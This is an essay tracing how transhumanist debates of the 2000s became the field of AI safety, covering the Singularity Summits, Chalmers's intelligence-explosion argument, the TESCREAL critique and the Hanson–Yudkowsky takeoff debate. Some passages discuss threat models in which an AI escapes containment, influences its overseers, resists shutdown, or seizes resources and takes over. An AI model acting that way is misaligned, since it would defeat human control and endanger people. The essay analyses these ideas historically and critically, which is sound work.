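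The listener who repeated her figures also objected that SIAI was working on the less likely kind of AI. He gave only a 20% chance to the "clean" kind SIAI was studying, which people could prove things about, and 60% to a "messy" kind that develops by experiment. SIAI's advice might therefore be useless for messy AI, and it could do damage if it discouraged safety research on it. This objection has held up better than the others, because today's AI systems are about as messy as he feared.

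Before the 2010 Summit, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in its *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think SIAI was a good place to donate. In the comments he compared its case to Pascal's mugging, the problem that Bostrom couldn't solve. Karnofsky was willing to pay for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion people if he trusted the figure, but here he had no figure he could trust. It also bothered him that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money.

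Nick Beckstead, another commenter, replied that people can be confident a probability is above some low threshold without knowing it exactly. He compared a donation to a swing-state vote in an American presidential election, which can be worth casting even though it has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive. His reply is sound for the danger itself, since few people could honestly say that the chance of an AI disaster was below one in a million, but not for the claim Karnofsky doubted, which was that a particular charity would reduce the danger.

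Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a reply from Salamon's own side, drew the opposite practical conclusion. It noted that both Salamon and Yudkowsky had dwelt on how badly humans make decisions, and took this as an excellent reason to develop AI "as fast as possible". But a machine that reasons better than people while pursuing the wrong goal is worse than a muddled human, which had been the point of Salamon's first talk. The post also objected that her calculation ignored the welfare of the AIs, who might matter as much as we do. That is a fair addition if they are conscious.

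### Chalmers and his critics

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, came to the 2009 Summit as an outsider. According to the press reports collected in Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*, he doubted that copying a brain would lead to superintelligence. He suggested letting programs evolve inside a simulated world and selecting the cleverest. For safety, this world would have to be "leak-proof", so that the programs couldn't learn about us too early and escape. As The New Atlantis reported, Kurzweil replied that evening that nobody wanted merely to copy the brain, and that engineers would learn how intelligence works by copying it.

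Chalmers expanded the talk into a paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which SIAI says it helped him write. The paper restates Good's argument and makes its assumptions explicit. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

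1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Each step holds only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle gets in the way. The timetable is far more cautious than most of those presented at the Summits.

The second step requires an "extendible" method, one that engineers can improve to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to produce a superhuman child. Chalmers thought copying brains might have the same limitation. The third step requires that a machine 10% more intelligent also be at least 10% better at designing intelligent machines. Hanson had questioned a similar assumption in 1998, and Chalmers stated his clearly enough for others to challenge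 it.

He also gave up on the idea of a perfectly leak-proof simulated world. A simulation that lets no information out is useless, and once people look inside, the AI can influence them. He still recommended testing AIs in simulated worlds first.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published more than twenty replies in 2012. These are among the most important:

| Critic | Objection | How strong it is |
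|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott, computer scientist | Each generation's gain may be smaller than the last, so the series may level off before AI++ | Strong, because nobody had measured the gains |
| Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom | The fact that evolution produced us doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce, since only a planet where it succeeded has anyone to ask | Strong against one of Chalmers's reasons for step 1, but less important now that AI has advanced by other means |
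| Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist | A mind needs a body and a real world to learn from, so one sealed in a simulation can't become very intelligent | Mixed: programs have become superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves, but only in games with fixed rules |
| Robin Hanson | Conflict with AIs will resemble conflict between generations, so good laws and trade matter more than controlling the machines' values | Weak if the machines no longer need anything from people, since they could then change the laws |

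McDermott attacks the conclusion most directly. Hanson accepts that powerful machines will come, and asks whether people can live beside them without having designed their goals. Both objections are better than most critics' objections from the 1990s, because Chalmers had stated which premises a critic would have to deny.

### Concern or optimism?

By the time the paper appeared, the Summits had begun to move away from AI. About half the talks in 2010 were about bodies and brains, including one on a mouse that regrows its tissues. In 2011 IBM employees discussed Watson, the computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that technical progress had slowed. The 2012 programme had talks on viruses, personal genomes and the decline of violence. Speakers still disagreed about takeoff. Hanson described a world of emulated minds that required a soft takeoff,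 and then Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, said he would focus on a hard one.

SIAI's own messages were inconsistent. In April 2006 Kip Werking, a commenter on Fight Aging!, wrote that its members seemed far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov protested that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then quoted a statement on SIAI's website that the institute existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and said he wasn't confident of either a good or a bad outcome. Werking's confusion was reasonable, since visitors couldn't tell which parts of the site were out of date.

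Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that nobody there disputed that machines would overtake us, and that the speakers gave its reporter "plenty of reasons to worry" about how it would happen. But Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, argued at the same Summit that an AI built to search for new knowledge wouldn't threaten anyone, because killing us wouldn't help it. Bostrom had answered this argument seven years earlier with his hypothetical machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem.

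The audience did not accept every prediction. *Singularity Summit 2009* (Khan 2009) reports that when the engineer Itamar Arel predicted human-level AI in about ten years, most of the audience disagreed in a show of hands, and they were right. Khan went mainly to socialise, and judging by the crowd in the coffee room, so did many others. Some of the conversations there later mattered more for AI safety than the talks did.

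For the wider public, the Summits did more to spread optimism than concern. In February 2011, *Time* ran a cover story on the Singularity that described the previous year's Summit, and announced in the headline that man would become immortal in 2045. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists its conferences among its means of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, yet eight in nine talks were about other subjects. The broad programme may have attracted people who would not have attended a conference on AI safety, but it also let them leave thinking mostly about longer lives and faster computers.

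In 2009 Thiel asked the audience to vote on which of seven disasters worried them most. His list included robots that kill everyone and a Singularity that takes too long to happen.

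## Was the Singularity a religious or ideological idea, and does that matter?

Shortly before debating Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, John Horgan wrote that the Singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one. Critics had been saying similar things since at least 2000. Early critics compared transhumanists to believers waiting for the end of the world. Later critics accused them of distracting people from politics, and the most recent trace transhumanist ideas to the eugenics movement.

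These criticisms tend to mix up questions that need different kinds of evidence. Letters, citations and dated posts can show where transhumanists got their ideas, and surveys can show how many of them shared those ideas. None of this evidence can show how likely a machine is to kill everybody, which depends on how machines behave and what people do with them.

### Lanier and the "cybernetic totalists"

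In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) criticised a set of six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". He counted many of the people he criticised as friends. The beliefs included the claims that people are nothing more than patterns of information, that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, and that faster chips will improve the quality of software as well as its speed. The sixth was that computers would soon overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this belief an "eschatology", the theological term for a doctrine about the end of the world.

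Lanier thought the believers had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which crash. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Chips double in speed about every 18 months, but software hardly improves.
2. Before computers can design their own successors, somebody has to write the program that starts the process, and people have shown no sign of being able to.
3. Believers therefore hope that software will evolve by itself once the hardware is fast enough.
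4. But in every known system, the parts that change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

He gave his laptop as an example. Ten years earlier, a program had taken about an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster but took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown more quickly than the speed of disk connections. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save us from the robots.

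Lanier wrote that if the forecasts were at all credible, the most important question for humanity's future was whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because of human error. Later developments have mostly contradicted him. Neural networks have improved enormously with more data and computing power, without anyone writing their rules by hand. He complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", but today's AI systems are statistical.

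He was more perceptive about the people who use computers. He argued that a machine can pass Turing's test because the human judge has become less intelligent. Americans were already borrowing money they didn't need to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them. Better software doesn't remove this danger, because it gives people more reason to defer to it. Kaczynski's first scenario, in which people hand over one decision after another, involves the same kind of deference.

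Lanier wrote that whether computers deserve our empathy is ultimately a matter of faith, and that his own refusal to grant it rested on faith too. He could still fairly ask his opponents to admit the same about their own position.

Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, rejecting the label and accusing Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", in which people absorbed in today's difficulties overlook the long-term trend. His example was again the Human Genome Project, which is as poor a guide to progress in software as it is to progress in understanding the brain, because nobody knows how much work is left in either.

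The Extropians took the attack surprisingly well. Dan Fabulich told their list that the essay was "a fantastically good piece of work". Sandberg was less impressed overall, but he agreed that there was a lot of "badly thought out fluff" about the technological end times and admitted to writing some of it.

### Geraci's comparison with the apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, did the detailed comparison that Lanier had only suggested. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about AI, whose writers are frustrated by the limits of the body, expect machines to fill the cosmos with intelligence, and hope to join in by copying their minds into machines.

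Geraci's main evidence came from comparing books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient works such as 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and Revelation. For his 2010 book of the same title, he also spent time at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and talked to users of the virtual world Second Life, where some people hoped to live permanently.

Moravec's ideas do resemble religion, since he wanted to leave his body behind and didn't much mind if humanity went extinct. The resemblance is weaker for the literature on risk. In an apocalypse, good is guaranteed to win, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine saves no one, and his main point was that people might prevent it. Scientists are also most likely to make grand claims in popular books, so those books are a poor guide to what else they believed. Even the hopeful version differs from Christianity. Geraci and Robinson note that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld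 found the advocates of a posthuman future at odds with most of what Christians mean by transcendence.

Geraci also claimed, in the abstract of *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), that beliefs about transcendent computers and uploading "are the result of" Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs. Similarities between religious and transhumanist texts can't establish this, because people who fear death may independently invent similar ways to escape it. A better test would take engineers who had all read the same technical arguments and compare those who grew up in, say, India or Japan with those from Christian countries. If Geraci is right, the first group should be noticeably less inclined to believe the arguments.

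### Carrico on what transhumanists ignored

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, thought that transhumanists took real political problems and inflated them into religious ones. He called the result "superlative" futurism. Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, gave these examples:

| The real problem | What futurists turn it into | The divine quality it imitates |
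|---|---|---|
| Secure networks and usable software | The Singularity and Friendly AI | Knowing everything |
| Medical research and access to healthcare | Enhancement, uploading and immortality | Being able to do everything |
| A decent standard of living for all | Unlimited abundance from nanotechnology | Perfect goodness |

Carrico also argued that there is no "technology" in general, only particular technologies that people pay for, test, regulate and sell. In his view, people who talk about technology accelerating leave out those decisions and who profits from them. This is a good criticism of Kurzweil, whose curves make progress look like a natural force.

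His most interesting argument would hold even if the futurists were right about what is possible. In passages quoted in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, he wrote that if superintelligence ever arrived, its politics would come from many small struggles over everyday technical questions, and that arguments "in the abstract and years in advance" would clarify none of them. He also compared talk of existential risk to the language of the war on terror, on the grounds that both help the people already in power.

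The record partly supports Carrico. The Extropians spent years discussing defences against nanotechnological weapons that nobody has built. But some problems need early attention. If nobody knows how to give a machine the right goals, it would be reckless to wait until the machine is nearly finished before working on that problem.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim about distraction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe, but it didn't make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but legislators' time and donors' money are more limited than worry, so existential risk could still draw them away from present harms.

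Carrico was less reliable about the technology. In 2013 he wrote that we should no more expect Moore's law to produce a superintelligent AI any time soon than expect a growing pile of sand or abacuses to do so. Chips alone don't think, but the programs that later learned to converse needed far more computing power than anyone was using in 2013.

The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon agreed that superlative thinking was nonsensical and harmful, but in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009) he denied that transhumanism depends on it. Carrico held that whatever remained of transhumanism without superlative thinking would amount to positions he already supported, such as universal healthcare and reproductive choice.

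The comments on Carrico's blog contain the clearest argument over whether any of this matters. In 2007 the commenter "Utilitarian" conceded in *The Superlative Summary* that the Singularity shared some features with religion. He pointed out that people use both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics in the hope of getting well, so "analysis of substance seems unavoidable". Another commenter, jimf, answered that nobody inside the movement could do that analysis impartially, because it was a cult. When Utilitarian asked which forecasts he found dubious, jimf recalled a member of a mailing list who claimed to have "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" while trying to write an AI. Jimf took this to mean that the group thought a lone amateur might build one by accident. He put the chance of that at zero, and Utilitarian agreed that it was close to zero.

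Utilitarian replied to the charge of cultism that the movement had several prominent figures who criticised one another, and that it needed cleverer outsiders to examine the problem. Jimf suspected that such people had better things to do. Some eventually did examine it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest award for their work on neural networks and began warning in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. They had read some of the same arguments, so their judgement wasn't wholly independent, but neither had come up through the transhumanist movement.

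### The TESCREAL thesis

The recent criticism is more historical. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading through space and merging with technology, and rationalism means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Their 2024 paper and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, examine why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence.

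Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of this effort are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build such machines, and that its members use the language of safety to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of the connection.

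Transhumanism does have a connection with eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because less talented people had more children. He thought genetic engineering would probably make this irrelevant, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses choosing embryos for intelligence.

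How much this proves depends partly on what "eugenics" means. The word literally means "good birth" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Eugenics*, 2014), but people associate it with forced sterilisation and Nazi mass murder. Transhumanists generally want parents, not the state, to choose. That difference is important but not a complete defence, because the early eugenicists used persuasion as well as force. *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, an essay published partly in response to the accusations against Bostrom, uses the word so broadly that it covers most of the public and can't distinguish transhumanists from their critics.

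It is harder to connect eugenics to the arguments about AI risk. Good reasoned from the design of machines, Moravec from computing power, and Omohundro from the theory of rational choice. The movement got its name from Huxley, but those arguments would be the same without him. To show that eugenics shaped them, a historian would need evidence that Good, Moravec or Omohundro took from eugenicists a belief they wouldn't otherwise have held.

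### Bostrom's message of 1996

The most damaging evidence came from the archive of the Extropians' mailing list. In 1996 Bostrom, then a student in his early twenties, told the list that he liked offensive statements if they were logically correct. His example was the claim that black people are more stupid than white people, which he said he believed. He said that he didn't dislike black people or want anyone to treat them badly, but that most listeners would hear the claim as hatred, and he illustrated what they would hear with a hateful sentence containing a racial slur.

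Bostrom published the message in January 2023, with an apology, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing posts. He repudiated it completely, called his use of the slur repulsive, and said that he had apologised within a day of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, food and healthcare was deeply unfair. He said that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his field and that he would leave it to others.

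That last answer angered many readers, who thought he still held the belief even though he had withdrawn the words. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned what he had written. On the movement's forum, some members defended him and others called the apology inadequate. Oxford University opened an investigation. According to Bostrom, the university told him in August of that year that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

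The message shows that one of the movement's central figures held a racist belief in 1996 and felt able to express it on the list, but not how many members agreed with him. A systematic count of similar posts and the objections to them would be much better evidence than a few quotations, and the archive is large enough for one.

### Was effective altruism a Trojan horse?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, called it "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" in *Effective Altruism* (2023). She argued that transhumanists first presented their programme as humanitarian work and later made it part of effective altruism under the name of longtermism. In a companion paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, she wrote that the movement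 had from the beginning talked about global poverty to the public and new recruits, and about AI and existential risk to its inner circle.

Transhumanists and effective altruists had close ties. In 2006 the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009, wrote a paper with Bostrom that defended improving human intelligence. But a Trojan horse requires somebody to plan the deception, and the evidence for that is mixed. Holden Karnofsky, whose GiveWell supplied much of effective altruism's research on charities, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012 that argued against donating to it. Transhumanists were also worrying about catastrophe on their own mailing list in the late 1990s, so they can't have invented the worry to win over aid workers a decade later.

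A simpler explanation is that many effective altruists followed their own method. Someone who chooses charities by multiplying the lives saved by the chance of success will be vulnerable to Bostrom's argument, where the number of lives is astronomical. Private letters or minutes from around 2009 to 2012 could decide between the two explanations. They would support Gleiberman if they showed that founders already cared most about AI and agreed to talk about malaria first.

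In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) criticises effective altruism's method. She argues that effective altruists combine mainstream economics with the view that right action means getting the biggest measurable return. As a result, she says, they treat strategic investment as the model for all giving and don't ask whether the economic system does harm. This criticism is stronger than the Trojan horse argument because readers can assess it without knowing about personal connections in Oxford.

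### Did they all believe the same things?

James Hughes, who had accused the Extropians of millennialism in 2002, defended transhumanists against the TESCREAL thesis. In 2023 he and Eli Sennesh, a brain researcher, published *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that the critics had lumped together very different philosophies and blamed them on a Silicon Valley cabal, as conspiracy theorists do. They wanted the left to develop its own futurism instead. They were still disputing the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

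It is unfair to call Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument a "conspiracy theory", because the overlaps between the groups are public. Almost every letter of the acronym fits Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But groups that share members can still differ. Polls that Hughes cited found far more libertarians among the Extropians than in the World Transhumanist Association, even though these are the two groups one would most expect to agree.

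Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is very little help in predicting someone's views on policy, since it covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want an international ban. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, argues that the boosters and the doomers have common origins and are disagreeing within a shared tradition. Many of them do believe that a posthuman future could be enormously valuable. Cremer and Kemp had already criticised that belief in the field of existential risk without using an acronym.

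A survey could measure how much more they share by asking people in each movement separate questions about enhancement, distant generations, racial differences, democracy and AI, then checking whether the answers correlate. The "bundle" would be real if someone's view of uploading predicted their views on race and democracy. If it predicted little beyond their view of technology, the label would mostly describe a social network.

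The argument has since moved into books for a general audience. Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), attacks technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence and space settlement as both scientifically weak and ideological. Adam Kirsch, in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), treats transhumanists and people who would welcome human extinction for nature's sake as two sides of one revolt. Ćirković (2026) calls this a "false symmetry" in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of both books. He is not neutral, since he edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, but wanting humans to go extinct is fairly different from wanting them to live longer.

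### Does it change the odds of a catastrophe?

An idea's origin can't make it false. But critics may reply that if religion or ideology explains why people fear AI, we have no reason to share the fear. This is partly correct, and a hypothetical example shows its limits.

Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. You then learn that many clever people are worried, and you think they are four times as likely to worry if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%. Now a critic persuades you that these people needed an apocalypse and would have worried just as much either way. Their worry is then no evidence, so you go back to 5%. You have no reason to go lower, and you still have to consider any arguments you hadn't already taken into account.

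The criticism matters most when the evidence is opinion, as in the 2008 Oxford survey. A reader who accepts half of Geraci's argument should give that survey's answers less weight. The criticism matters least when anyone can check the work, as with an experiment on whether a model resists being switched off.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci considers the argument that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, so perhaps we shouldn't expect this one to. He also notes that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to real technological achievements, which earlier prophets couldn't do. The record of failed prophecies is good evidence against promises of paradise, but it is nearly worthless against predictions of extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

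Some predictions that follow a religious pattern have also come partly true. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), "atomic bombs" destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors establish a peaceful world state. Atomic bombs were built 31 years later, though the world state never came. A reader in 1914 who dismissed the whole story as a secular Book of Revelation would have been wrong about the bombs.

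The argument from origins can also be made against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that much of what Gebru and Torres say about millenarianism echoes Christian debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that is true, it doesn't refute their criticism.

Gebru and Torres make one argument that bears directly on danger. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises it as the claim that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because they know what it is for, but they have no such specification for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks. The argument does not depend on the history of eugenics, and Yudkowsky, who now wants to stop the training of more powerful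 general systems, could accept most of it.

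## How did this discussion become the field of AI safety?

In November 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky resumed the argument about takeoff they had started on the Extropians' list ten years earlier. They wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that staff of the Future of Humanity Institute had helped to found in 2006, according to Ough. Transhumanist ideas reached the people who now work on AI safety partly through these posts, and also through a bestselling book, a few rich donors and some meetings with mainstream computer scientists.

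### The debate over "foom"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities. Both men expected enormous change. Hanson thought the world economy might double every few weeks or months once machines could do people's work. They disagreed about whether one system would pull far ahead of everyone else or the gains would spread across the economy.

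Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool had a set of tools that were good for improving one another, and it planned to keep the improvements secret until it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince readers that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His project seemed a good candidate for the kind of rapid self-improvement that might let a small team take over the world. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones,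 and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought farming and industry had spread fairly evenly because people could copy them, and that information now leaks even more easily.

Yudkowsky preferred a different precedent, the human brain, which is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's yet gave humans control of the planet. He thought the deciding factor was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to improve. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without changing their brains, whereas an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing.

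Each man relied heavily on one or two historical cases, and neither case is very close to AI. Rival laboratories can learn from each other by hiring each other's staff, for example, but chimpanzees had no similar way to learn from humans. Suppose that the leading AI system doubles its ability every month, and that rivals can copy each improvement three months later. The leader is then never more than 2³ = 8 times ahead. If it doubles its ability every day, the same delay puts it 2⁹⁰ times ahead, which is about a billion billion billion. Leaks therefore keep the race close only if they are fast compared with the improvements. The speed of improvement depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, a question Hanson had raised in 1998.

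Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson reported that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the debate may mainly have made people less sure.

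Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such debates are philosophical disagreements about the history of technology rather than about the machines. That fits the choice between Engelbart and the brain well. But some of the dispute is about facts that people can eventually check, and Hanson and Yudkowsky both guessed wrong about how AI would advance. Hanson expected uploaded minds to come first, and Yudkowsky expected a small project with a few deep insights. Yudkowsky scorned people who hoped that neural networks would produce intelligence without anyone understanding how. So far Hanson has been closer on the main question, since several companies have models of similar ability. But people still direct the research, so nobody has yet tested the feedback loop that Yudkowsky had in mind.

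### How one side became the standard account

In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new forum, LessWrong, while Hanson stayed on *Overcoming Bias*. Newcomers to LessWrong were told to read Yudkowsky's essays first, so many of them encountered Hanson's objections only through Yudkowsky's replies. The posts and comments are still public and easy to follow, but it's much harder to say how many readers changed their careers because of them.

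Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to people who would never have read a forum. It began as one chapter of a book about catastrophic risks in general, Ough writes, and then took over the whole book. Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, its optimisation power grows with its intelligence. The outcome then depends, as in Kurzweil's equations, on how quickly further gains get harder. Bostrom couldn't measure recalcitrance either, but he suggested reasons it might be low around the human level. For example, a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb a whole library.

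Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and that the leading project might gain enough of an advantage to form a singleton. He combined this with his earlier arguments that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Most people came to use "AI risk" to mean the resulting scenario, in which one machine with a fixed goal escapes control and takes over.

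Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. The next year Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI. Warning people about a very powerful technology can also make it seem worth having, and Ough raises the possibility that people like Altman would have been less alert to the power of such machines if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

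Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, told Ough that Bostrom's scenario of a single machine breaking out and taking over now seems outdated, because AI appears to be developing as many systems. But he thought it harsh to call this a mistake, since Bostrom was writing before there was much AI to study. Baum also acknowledged that AI might still develop as Bostrom described.

### Donors and the start of DeepMind

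James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, the largest gift the university had ever received. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the institute's folklore, Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner, but Ough heard this second-hand, Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013. There is better evidence that the philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and that Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. Martin already knew of Bostrom, who had appeared in a documentary Martin produced.

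Peter Thiel supported the Singularity Institute (SIAI) from the middle of the decade, and its published donor list eventually showed that he had given about $1.6 million in total. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with shaping Thiel's early investments in AI and helping to connect him with DeepMind, the London company that became Google's main AI laboratory.

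Two of DeepMind's three founders spoke at the 2010 Summit. According to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, Demis Hassabis spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning, and Shane Legg spoke about universal measures of intelligence. Legg had known this circle for years, because he had worked for Ben Goertzel around 2000. In 2011, while he was building DeepMind, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", which is good first-hand evidence that at least one founder shared the worry.

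Accounts differ on where Hassabis met Thiel. LittleSis, a database of powerful people, places the meeting at the conference, while Hassabis remembers a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the *New York Times*, in an interview quoted by Business Insider. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

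Hassabis's version is the better evidence, and it gives the Summit a smaller role than people sometimes claim. The Summit gave him access to an investor he had already picked out, but he had prepared for a year and would probably have found another way to get it. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and on interviews with Legg and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman. DeepMind's origins are therefore well recorded, though mostly by people with a reason to make the story a good one. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in 2014.

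Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, came to the subject by reading Yudkowsky. He met Yudkowsky in 2009, began giving money to SIAI, and spoke at the 2011 Summit. A commenter on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently Tallinn himself, says that he wasn't in DeepMind's first funding round, although people often describe him as one of its original backers. The commenter says his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, a stake that could give him a hearing but hardly any control.

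### Computer scientists take a look

While Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing, the main professional body for AI researchers was holding its own inquiry. In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a panel to consider the long-term future of the field, including whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel's charge mentioned Good and Vinge. The 25 members AAAI listed were leading academic and industry researchers, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. Only one, Sebastian Thrun, had spoken at a Singularity Summit.

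Nineteen AI researchers met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), stressed that the biologists had met in an emergency, during a moratorium on some experiments, whereas AI researchers were openly disappointed with their own progress. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a "coming singularity" and of any large-scale loss of control. It wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely these things were.

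But the interim report doesn't explain why they were unlikely. It refers instead to "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The members knew how badly their programs worked in 2009, which was a good reason to doubt a takeoff within a few years, but a poor reason to doubt one within fifty. The panel was more useful on what to do. It recommended research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion". The panel also warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to study and attack their targets, though it didn't think this had happened yet.

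About five years later Selman, one of the panel's chairs, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides published by the Future of Life Institute, that the panel had found the warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because computers had begun to interpret images and sound. Neural networks built on ideas from the 1980s had started to work once engineers had several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman counted this as support for Moravec's view that a lack of hardware had held AI back, and admitted that his profession hadn't expected it.

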